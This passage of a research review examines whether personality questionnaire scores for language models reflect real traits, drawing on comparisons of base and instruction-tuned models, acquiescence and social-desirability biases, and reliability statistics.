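| Llama 2 70B | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.00 → 0.80 | −0.02 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.09 |
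| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 or less | 0.82 or more | 0.04 → 0.80 | 0.01 → 0.40 |

The tuned model had the higher convergent validity correlation in all 30 comparisons (six model pairs, five traits each). These comparisons are not independent, because the five traits in each pair come from the same two models, and three of the pairs are different sizes of Llama 2. Counting each pair once is fairer. If tuning made no difference, all six pairs would favour the tuned model with a probability of 1 in 64, so the direction of the effect is still fairly certain.

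The size of the effect varies more. In Mistral 7B, tuning raised the agreement between the two tests from none to a weak 0.28, and the alphas stayed mostly in the unacceptable range. Discriminant validity also improved less than convergent validity. Three of the six tuned models barely reached the cut-off of 0.40. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, Serapio-García and colleagues report 0.42 in one table and 0.39, below the cut-off, in another. The average correlation between different traits in these tuned models ranged from 0.20 to 0.54. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a prompt that raised one trait score also tended to change the others considerably.

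Larger models answered more consistently only if they had been tuned. The average convergent correlation rose from 0.69 in the tuned PaLM model with 8 billion parameters to 0.90 in the one with 540 billion, but it stayed at zero in the base Llama 2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A tuned model with 8 billion parameters was also far more consistent than a base model with 62 billion.

The base models were unreliable in two ways, which the alphas alone do not show. Serapio-García and colleagues also report Guttman's lambda-6, which rises when each item's answers are predictable from the answers to the other items. Random answers to 60 items from 1,250 respondents would score about 0.05. The base Llama 2 models scored at most 0.12, so their answers to different items were almost unrelated. Base PaLM scored between 0.92 and 0.99, so its answers were closely related, but its alphas were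 low or negative. The prompt may have pushed all of its ratings up or down at once, regardless of the items' content. Flipping the reverse-keyed items would then make half of the answers cancel out the other half, and the total would hardly vary. Consistent with this, base PaLM's correlations between different traits averaged 0.29 in size, compared with 0.05 for the same trait on two tests.

The researchers also gave the models 11 other scales, covering positive and negative moods, aggression, values and creativity, to check whether the personality scores relate to them as they do in people. Psychologists call this criterion validity. Tuned models mostly did better again. In the largest tuned PaLM, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity. Agreeableness in the PaLM family was an exception. Agreeable people tend to score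 low on aggression, and all PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more showed this pattern reasonably well, including the base model. So a base model's answers can show some of the expected correlations even when their overall reliability is poor. These results only compare questionnaire answers with each other, not with the model's behavior elsewhere.

### What the biographies contribute

Each respondent in these figures is a prompt that gives the model a short biography. Serapio-García and colleagues call the biographies generic, and many are, such as those about gardening or rap music. Others contain statements that nearly answer items on the questionnaire. One includes the sentence "I'm usually very shy", another includes "People notice how organized I am", and a third mentions depression, anxiety and rarely going out.

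If a model gives low extraversion ratings on both tests for all 25 prompts about the shy person, one for each combination of introductory phrase and closing part, and high ratings on both for an outgoing person, the two tests will correlate strongly. The correlation then measures how consistently the model infers a character from a description and answers as that character. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so its answers may not depend on the biography, in which case the correlation will be near zero.

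Serapio-García and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They note that reliability and validity improve along with scores on tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, and they suspect that the same abilities produce both improvements. Another of their experiments supports this. They added trait adjectives to the biographies at nine strengths, for example from "extremely silent" to "extremely talkative", and gave the personality test again. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the scores followed the requested level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A model that can take on any requested level of extraversion will easily pass a test of whether it keeps to a biography.

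The biographies also make the sample look larger than it is. The reported significance levels are calculated as if the 1,250 prompts were separate respondents, but there are only 50 descriptions, each repeated in 25 wordings. This hardly matters for the large differences between base and tuned models, but it matters more for finer comparisons, such as whether a Δ of 0.41 is really better than one of 0.39.

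Removing the biographies would not solve the problem, because with only 25 wordings left, a steady tuned model might vary too little for the correlations to mean anything. The study therefore gives strong evidence that tuned models can answer coherently in the role of a described person when instructed to, but much less evidence about how a model answers when the prompt describes nobody.

### Repeating the questions without a biography

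Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that case in *The Personality Illusion*. They compared six matched pairs with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: two from the Llama 3 series, two from Qwen2.5, and one each from Mistral and OLMo 2. The models answered the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which asks about self-control and the pursuit of goals. Instead of biographies, the researchers used three default system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation). They ran each prompt three times at each of three temperatures, giving 27 outputs per item. The spread of those outputs reflects both repeat stability and prompt stability.

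To compare the spread, they used Levene's test in the version based on the median. It replaces each score x with its distance from the middle of its group:

d = |x − median|

It then tests whether these distances are larger on average in one group than in the other. The tuned models varied significantly less on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation. The difference in agreeableness was not significant (p = 0.54).

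The size of the fall is less clear. In their introduction, Han and colleagues report a fall of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation without naming a measure of spread. In a figure caption, they report a fall of 60 to 66% in the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The two sets of numbers probably describe different statistics. Even if the first pair were falls in standard deviation, converting them to variance (the standard deviation squared) would give 1 − 0.600² = 64% for the Big Five and 1 − 0.549² = 70% for self-regulation. The second figure is outside the caption's range, and the median absolute deviation involves no squaring. It is safest to say that the spread fell by between two fifths and two thirds, and to rely on the significance tests only for the direction.

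Even those tests are likely to give p-values that are too small as a guide to other models. Each group has 162 scores per trait, 27 from each of six models, but scores from the same model are not independent. The tests also pool the models in each group, so the spread includes differences between models. If tuning had moved all six models towards the same profile, the spread would have shrunk even if each model had remained as erratic as before. Counting how many pairs became steadier on each trait would separate these two effects, though with six pairs it could at best reach the 1-in-64 level of the earlier study.

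Han and colleagues also tested whether the traits are related as they are in people, where self-regulation tends to go with conscientiousness and low neuroticism. They predicted the self-regulation score from the Big Five, separately for base and tuned models. The size of the coefficients below suggests that they are in points of the self-regulation scale, although the researchers describe the scores as standardised.

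| Trait | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Openness | not significant | 15.23 |
| Extraversion | not significant | 23.33 |
| Neuroticism | not significant | −16.27 |

The tuned models' pattern mostly matches findings in people, although the human results on extraversion are mixed. The base models already showed weaker versions of two of the expected links, so some structure was present before tuning. In the tuned models, every desirable trait goes with more self-control and the one undesirable trait goes with less. This could reflect an organised character or a general tendency to give answers that look good, and correlations of this kind are not enough to determine which.

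### Could sharper probabilities explain the change?

A model's answers can become more consistent without the model forming any new preference. The second column below shows made-up probabilities that a base model might assign to the five options. The third column shows the result of cubing each probability and dividing by the sum of the cubes. Lowering the temperature from 1 to one third has exactly this effect, and post-training could have a similar one.

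| Option | Share before | Share after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 3.45 | 3.78 |
| Standard deviation | 1.07 | 0.58 |

Option 4 is still the most likely answer, and the other options keep their ranking. But the standard deviation of sampled answers has fallen by 46%, about as much as Han and colleagues report. Sharper probabilities alone could therefore produce a drop that large.

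They could also produce part of the closer links between traits. Random noise in two scores hides some of the correlation between them:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability here is the share of a score's variance that is not noise. If the true correlation between two scores is 0.60, the observed correlation would be only 0.18 when both scores have a reliability of 0.30, and 0.54 when both have a reliability of 0.90. Sharpening can therefore reveal a weak link, but it cannot create one, because a true correlation of zero stays at zero even with less noise. If sharpening fully explained the tuned models' links, those links would already have to exist in the base models, hidden by noise. The weaker links for conscientiousness and agreeableness suggest that some of them did.

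Researchers could test this directly by reading the option probabilities of both models, lowering the base model's temperature until its probabilities are as concentrated as the tuned model's, and then comparing the answers. Any remaining difference in the traits or the links between them would need another explanation. Han and colleagues varied the temperature, but they used the same settings for both kinds of model, which doesn't make their probabilities equally concentrated.

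Sharpening is a poorer explanation for the results of Serapio-García and colleagues, because they kept only the most probable option, and sharpening never changes which option that is. This argument is strongest for PaLM, where they ranked the options directly by probability. For the other families they used constrained decoding, and the base Llama 2 answers look odd for a method that always takes the top option. A fixed habit of answering should make the items shift together as the prompt changes, as PaLM's did, but the Llama items varied almost independently, like random draws. If the software actually drew at random from the permitted options, sharper probabilities would explain part of the gap in consistency between the base and tuned Llama and Mistral models too.

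### How steady are tuned models?

A tuned model's answers can be much more consistent than its base model's without being very consistent. Three more recent studies show how much variation remains in tuned models, but they tested no base models, so they cannot show how much of the consistency comes from tuning.

Models appear most consistent when the same questions are simply repeated. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine deployed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires totalling 157 items. Each model answered every item five times in English and five times in Chinese, with each item in a separate request. Most models gave nearly the same answers from run to run. A classifier trained on the other runs identified which model had produced a new run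 from its answers with 81 to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The two Claude models had nearly identical profiles, which may account for some of the errors.

Those figures leave out many of the items. When a model refused or gave no usable rating, the researchers asked again, up to a total of five attempts, and kept the first valid answer. Even so, 13.32% of the items remained unanswered. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of its items unanswered, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left only 1.94%. The gaps were most common on scales that require a self-description, such as extraversion and emotional stability, and rare on scales about dominance or cruelty. Their pattern was distinctive enough that the classifier could identify the model from the gaps alone 67 to 78% of the time.

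Changing the order of the items affects the answers more. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave tuned models the BFI and the Short Dark Triad in 250 random orders, running most of the experiments at temperature zero (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026). Earlier questions and answers stayed in the models' context, so a new order changed the conversation before each item. Across the 250 runs, answers to the same item varied less in larger models, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

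Tosato and colleagues consider this instability serious enough to question the use of such models in medicine and education. The figure can also be read more mildly, since a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Averaging over the items of a trait would usually reduce the variation further, unless all the items moved together. Judging the models fairly would also require the same figure for people who retake the test in a new order. However, the researchers note that larger models give more extreme answers, and answers at the end of the scale have less room to vary, which may explain part of the improvement with size.

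Their other experiments show that the sources of variation depend on the size of the model:

| Change | Models under 50 billion parameters (19) | Larger models (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the items, compared with reordering them | no significant difference | more variation |
| Keeping earlier answers in view, compared with separate items | more variation | less variation |

Each item had 100 rewordings. The larger models' answers were more consistent over a long conversation but varied more with the phrasing, although four models is a small sample to generalise from. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before.

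Letting the models reason step by step before answering increased the variation in their answers. Tosato and colleagues ran this comparison at temperature 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at zero, so random sampling also contributed to the variation. They suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then arrives at a different rating. In the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, reasoning made the token probabilities more concentrated when the model wrote each rating, but the ratings differed more from run to run. A model can therefore give its rating a high probability and still produce a different one on the next run, because the text before the rating may already have determined it.

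Describing a situation to the models moves their scores further. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four tuned models with the NEO-FFI, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60. The scores hardly varied over five trials with no situation described. The researchers then told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six events, such as a marriage or a job loss. When told it had been through a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. Each trait has 12 items, so these changes average nearly one step per item on the five-point scale.

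The sizes of these shifts call for some caution. Yu and colleagues' table of average coefficients lists divorce as the event with the smallest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, but their text reports changes of more than 12 points in three of its traits after a divorce. Increases and decreases may have cancelled out in the averages. The direction of the shifts is also expected if the model was following its prompt, since each prompt told it to consider the situation, and a recently divorced person might well report more anxiety. The experiment shows that a stable score under a neutral prompt describes only the answers to that prompt, and that adding a sentence of context can produce a different stable score.

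The software around a model also affects its answers. Yu and colleagues tested two agent frameworks built on GPT-4o-mini, which are programs that give a language model a role and let it work through a task in steps. When the prompt named a place, the conscientiousness score of GPT-4o-mini on its own typically fell by about 2 points. In one of the frameworks, AutoGen, it fell by nearly 20 for several places. The model was the same, so the difference came from the framework's instructions and procedure.

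The language of the test has a similar effect. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the models scored higher on average for authority, loyalty and extraversion in Chinese than in English, and lower for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. *AIPsychoBench* also found that scores vary significantly with language. The models were still recognisable across languages, though less so. A classifier trained on the English answers identified the model from its Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% in the other direction.

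Shao and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The scores of GPT-5.4 and its smaller variant changed little, while those of other models shifted more, and scores on the moral values questionnaire changed the most. The researchers ran the second version in June 2026, about two months after the first, so providers may have updated some of the models in between. A changed score for a deployed model can therefore come from the wording or from an update, and only running both versions at the same time would show which.

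## Is a tuned model's steady profile a trait or a habit of answering?

A tuned model that gives the same ratings on every run may be following the content of the items, or it may have a habit, such as choosing 4, that has little to do with them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by using reverse-keyed items, but not by repeating the test. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) turned this idea into a measurement model in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and applied it to 56 tuned models.

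### An answer in three parts

Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as the midpoint of the scale plus three terms:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

The midpoint m is 3 on a five-point scale, and θᵢ is the respondent's trait, expressed on the same scale. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so a strong trait raises answers to the first kind and lowers answers to the second. The response bias bᵢ shifts every answer by the same amount regardless of keying, and is negative for a respondent who leans towards the low end of the scale. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is noise.

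Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is a respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before anyone flips them, then:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait, which gives one estimator for each:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

A respondent with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4 has a trait score of 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4 and a bias of 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8. The forward-keyed items alone would give a score of 4.2, and the reverse-keyed items alone, after flipping, would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. The same respondent looks clearly extraverted on the forward-keyed items and slightly introverted on the reverse-keyed ones, and the gap of 1.6 between the two scores is twice the bias.

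A model that always answers 4 has a trait score of 3 + 0/2 = 3 and a bias of 8/2 − 3 = 1. Its answers are steady but contain no information about the trait.

The equation treats trait and bias as independent, but on a bounded scale they are only roughly so. Both means have to stay between 1 and 5, so the trait's distance from 3 and the size of the bias can add up to at most 2. For example, a respondent with a trait score of 5 must have a bias of 0.

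### 56 models and 20,993 people

The same equation yields a test for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean have a low reverse mean, and the two means correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means rise and fall together. With many items, both means have a variance of about σ²(trait) + σ²(bias), and their covariance is σ²(bias) − σ²(trait). The correlation between them is therefore:

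ρ = (σ²(bias) − σ²(trait)) / (σ²(bias) + σ²(trait))

Rearranging gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = σ²(bias) / (σ²(trait) + σ²(bias)) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means all the differences come from the trait, 0 means they come equally from the trait and bias, and +1 means they all come from bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to 10 proprietary ones, including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models. They presented each item in a fresh chat at temperature zero. The questionnaire helps separate a trait from a habit of answering because 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared the models' answers with an archive of answers from 20,993 people.

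| Trait | ρ, all 56 models | ρ, without five constant models | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Models that agreed more strongly that they worry also tended to agree more strongly that they keep their cool.

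Five of the models each answered all 300 items with a single number: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gemma-3-1b-it, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410 and TildeOpen-30b. They range in size from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Such models raise the correlation because their forward and reverse means are identical. Without them, the formula still gives bias shares of about 78 to 87%.

Among the open models, larger models were not significantly less biased on any trait. The correlation between bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

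Meyer and colleagues also find that every model is more biased than the average human across personality and risk questionnaires. The average human has a bias of 0.09, while the models range from 0.15 to 0.99. This comparison understates how biased individual people are, because averaging over thousands of respondents cancels noise and biases that run in opposite directions. The best models are much closer to the human range when compared with the median person, which is a fairer comparison.

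### How a bias passes for reliability

The researchers then added 24 measures of risk preference, some of which were questionnaires and others tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can have reverse-keyed items too, because the risky lottery is option A in some problems and option B in others. A model that always picks B therefore shows no consistent preference for risk. The 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to evenly balanced. Across them, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in the models' answers, which is used to compute Cronbach's alpha. In people, the correlation was −0.41.

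A little algebra shows why a bias has this effect. Let the bias alone make the raw answers to any two items correlate at c. Flipping the reverse-keyed items turns the correlation between a forward and a reverse item into −c and leaves the others alone. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average correlation on a long scale becomes:

average correlation = c(1 − 2p)²

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation was 0.61. If that came from a habit of answering, making a quarter of the items reverse-keyed would lower it to 0.15, and making half of them reverse-keyed would lower it to 0. A genuine trait would leave it unchanged, because reverse-scoring restores the agreement between the two kinds of item. The models' results followed the first pattern. Alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on the one-sided instruments, which most psychologists would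 readily accept, but turned negative on balanced ones, reaching −0.52 on one task. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that alpha collapsed once the reversed extraversion items were counted, which fits the same explanation.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether their own method had produced this result. They kept earlier items in view, read the option probabilities instead of generated answers, and reversed the response scale. In all ten combinations the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. The result was not simply due to models misreading "not", since leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items with a negation hardly changed the forward-reverse correlations. Reversing the scale for every item can't separate trait from bias, because the bias still pushes all the answers the same way. Reversing it for only half of the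 items might separate them without new items, but the researchers have not tried this.

They conclude that earlier reliability figures for language models need re-evaluation. The high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found in tuned models should mostly hold up. If 24 of a trait's 60 IPIP-NEO items are reverse-keyed, even a bias that shifts every raw answer by the same amount would not by itself produce a high alpha. After the reversed items are flipped, the total contains only 36 − 24 = 12 times the bias, so its variance is 144 times that of a single item. The item variances add up to 60 times that of a single item, so alpha is 60/59 × (1 − 60/144) = 0.59. Most of the tuned models scored above 0.80, although their answers may have followed the biographies in the prompts.

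### Agreeing with opposite statements

An earlier study had already found the bias in three well-known chat models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave 50 Big Five items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model, and compared them with just over a million people who had taken the test online. They flipped the reverse-keyed answers and subtracted their mean from the forward mean. In the notation above, this "agree bias" is:

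F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6 = 2b

The response bias b was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while people averaged close to zero. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the probability of a value that large in the human sample was below 0.005.

An index that subtracts the reverse-keyed mean from the forward-keyed mean measures yea-saying only if the analyst flips the reverse-keyed answers first. Without flipping, the difference, F − R, contains the trait and none of the bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, corrects this mistake in its own earlier scoring. GPT-5.4-mini's excess agreement was 1.29 standard deviations on the original index and 0.21 after the correction, so most of the apparent yea-saying had come from answers that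 fit the content of the questions.

Sühr and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers have the same structure as people's. Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers are correlated. In human samples, the 60 items of the BFI-2, a revised version of the BFI, form five such groups, one for each trait, and the reverse-keyed items in each group correlate negatively with the forward-keyed ones. To make the answers vary, the researchers gave each model 100 short descriptions of a person, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. None of the three models reproduced the five groups. GPT-4 came closest, separating forward- from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also find that the Big Five collapse into fewer factors.

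None of this showed up in alpha. With each item in a separate prompt, average alpha was 0.85 for Llama 2 and 0.90 for GPT-4, close to the 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues also used the comparative fit index to test whether a single trait could explain the items meant to measure it. A score of 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. Llama 2 scored 0.47 and GPT-4 0.74, but the index is demanding, and people scored only 0.79. The contrast was clearer when the researchers split each trait into three narrower parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. The fit then rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.50 for GPT-4.

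A model's answers can have a structure even if they lack the human one. Many questionnaire items assume a body or a social life, and Meyer and colleagues concede that "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong thing to ask a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* started instead from tendencies on which models are known to differ, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. Twelve candidate dimensions of this kind yielded five factors, which are not the Big Five.

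### Does post-training cause the bias?

All three models that Sühr and colleagues tested had been through preference training, and the researchers suggest that the agree bias could be a by-product of that training. People may prefer replies that agree with them. People also show a similar tendency to endorse statements whatever their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in people.

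Meyer and colleagues doubt this explanation. Training that rewards agreement should push every model towards "yes", but in their panel some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Training models to make a good impression doesn't explain the bias either. It would raise agreement with "I keep my cool" and lower agreement with "I worry about things", and because these items are keyed in opposite directions, the equation counts that pattern as trait rather than bias. They also rule out noise, since a model's bias stayed similar in direction and size within a questionnaire.

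These arguments count against a uniform effect of post-training, but post-training could still be a cause. Developers use different data and methods, which could teach one model to favour high numbers and another to be cautious. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, which they list as a limitation, so they can't tell whether a given model's bias appeared during post-training or before it.

The limited evidence from matched pairs of base and tuned models suggests that some of the answering habit existed before post-training. Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate lean towards "No" on factual yes/no questions in all of their models, base and tuned. This is evidence against the idea that post-training creates a habit of saying yes, although answers to factual questions are a poor guide to self-ratings.

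### Could tuned models share a trait?

The bias shares describe differences between models, so they are weak evidence of whether any one model has a trait. Two models could both be agreeable, with a trait level of 4.2, and differ in their answers only because they have opposite biases.

| | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
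| Model B | −0.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Each model agrees with the kind statements and disagrees with the unkind ones. But the trait doesn't vary between models, so bias accounts for all of the difference between them, a bias share of 100%. If post-training moved every model towards the same friendly profile, the bias share would rise even if each model's bias stayed the same.

Psychologists built these questionnaires to tell people apart, and a trait that everyone has to the same degree is useless for that purpose. But a shared trait may be the main result for someone studying what tuning does to a model.

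Models share much of their judgement on other tasks. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten tuned models rate over 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how exciting, concrete or funny they are. On average, 32.1% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between words on which the models agreed. Another 16.9% came from model-specific judgements of particular words, separate from any general tendency to rate high or low. The remaining 51% came from that general tendency and noise. The model-specific judgements were also consistent across dimensions, since a model's deviations on one dimension were easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than from those of other models. Response bias and model-specific judgement can therefore coexist. However, rating words is very different from describing oneself, and the study included no base models.

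Meyer and colleagues found that tuned models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of 3 on every personality trait. If the models were all agreeable and calm, their estimates would cluster well above 3 for agreeableness and well below 3 for neuroticism. A large majority of the models tested are open, and many are small, so this finding may not hold for the strongest models.

A matched comparison of two model sizes shows how much the results depend on the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (*BIG5-CHAT*, 2024) gave the BFI and a 120-item IPIP-NEO to two Llama 3 chat models without assigning them a character, as a baseline for experiments on changing a model's personality. They repeated each test five times at a temperature of 0.6.

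| Model and test | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 70B, BFI | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

The smaller model's BFI profile looks like that of an average person, and the simplest explanation is that the model chose 3, "neither agree nor disagree", almost every time. If it had answered 4 to everything, it would have scored (8 × 4 + 2 × 2)/10 = 3.6 on openness, because only two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed, but it scored 3.1. Random answers are also unlikely, because the averages would then have varied between runs, and on four of the five traits the standard deviation rounds to zero.

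Meyer and colleagues' equation can't detect a habit of choosing the midpoint. A model that always answers 3 gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 0, the same as a moderate person who reads each item carefully. They acknowledge that a fuller model would need a separate term for a midpoint preference. Some of the models near the midpoint in their panel may therefore have a strong midpoint habit that the equation counts as zero bias. The habit is also not fixed, since the smaller Llama's extraversion score rose to 3.4 on the other questionnaire.

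A habit of giving the same answer to every item cannot explain the larger model's scores. Four of the nine agreeableness items in the BFI are reverse-keyed, so a model with that habit would score between 2.8 (always answering 1) and 3.2 (always answering 5). The 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.6. For neuroticism, with three of eight items reversed, the range would be 2.5 to 3.5, and the model scored 2.1, so it must have responded to what the items meant. Its profile had the same direction on both tests but not the same size. Openness, for example, was 4.4 on the BFI and 3.6 on the IPIP-NEO.

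A model with a trait must answer according to what the items say, but answering that way doesn't prove it has the trait. A model that picked whatever sounds best would also produce the larger Llama's profile, with high scores on the welcome traits and a low score on neuroticism. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports that GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait as the prompt contained more of the questionnaire. A stable trait would not explain this shift, which is one sign that models do pick what sounds best. The effect should be weakest when each item is presented alone, as in Meyer and colleagues' study.

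## Which way does tuning move Big Five, values and dark-triad scores?

If tuned models pick whichever answer sounds best, they should score higher than their base models on every desirable trait and lower on every undesirable one. On Big Five questionnaires they mostly do. The pattern is weaker when a test asks for a decision instead of a self-description, and some dark-triad scores have gone up after tuning.

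### Big Five questionnaires: five traits or one scale?

Zierahn and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 244 models from 49 families. They first judged whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires make sense for a language model. They found the original items, which were written for people, inadequate, but judged versions adapted for language models good enough. They then gave every model the best of the five questionnaires. Direct comparisons of base models with their tuned versions suggested that post-training systematically shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. Scores shifted the same way in the six matched pairs that Han and colleagues tested, towards higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism.

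It is doubtful whether five separate traits moved. In the answers that Zierahn and colleagues collected, four of the Big Five collapsed into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. If four scores all correlate with each other at r, a single dimension accounts for this share of their variance:

share = (1 + 3r)/4 = (1 + 3 × 0.92)/4 = 0.94

A model's score on one of the four traits therefore predicts the other three almost exactly. This extends what Sühr and colleagues found in three chat models to a much wider range of models. Serapio-García and colleagues found much weaker correlations between different traits in tuned models, but the biographies in their prompts can vary the traits independently, for instance by describing someone who is shy and well organised.

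The single dimension could be social desirability, but a habit of agreeing could also produce it if most items are forward-keyed. Neuroticism helps separate the two explanations, because a habit of agreeing raises it along with the other traits, whereas a preference for good-sounding answers lowers it. The lower neuroticism in Han and colleagues' pairs therefore favours social desirability.

Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This puts a rough ceiling on the effect of tuning. Suppose that half the models were base models, and that tuning was the only thing that made models differ. Two equal groups whose averages lie d standard deviations apart add d²/4 to the variance, so:

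d = 2 × √0.03 = 0.35

On a scale where scores typically vary by one point, tuning would then move the average by about a third of a point. The ceiling would be higher if base models were a small minority, or if opposite shifts on different traits cancelled out in the total. A shift this small can still be systematic, and it is easy to detect if it recurs across many pairs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, found larger differences in an early comparison of OpenAI's models. They prompted each model with each BFI statement and its five answer options, using all 120 possible orders of the options and sampling three answers for each order. GPT-3 is the original 175-billion-parameter base model, and the other three are tuned.

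| Trait | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.23 | 3.91 | 4.14 | 4.21 | 3.67 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.19 | 3.41 | 3.65 | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Extraversion | 3.06 | 3.32 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Agreeableness | 3.30 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 4.44 | 3.78 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 | 2.84 | 2.91 | 2.32 | 2.90 |

All 15 differences from GPT-3 go in the desirable direction, as expected if the scores reflect a single scale of social desirability. If they reflected only that scale, the differences would also keep the same proportions from one model to the next, but they do not. GPT-4 scores 0.61 lower than GPT-3 on neuroticism, a difference about half as large as the one in agreeableness. GPT-3.5 scores 0.73 higher than GPT-3 on agreeableness but only 0.02 lower on neuroticism. Some of the differences may also come from pretraining, because OpenAI built the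 tuned models on later base models than the original GPT-3.

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 current tuned models 11 questionnaires in Russian. Almost all of the models scored high on neuroticism in the Eysenck Personality Inventory, a yes/no questionnaire. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna scored lowest. The study included no base models, so neuroticism may still have fallen during tuning from an even higher level.

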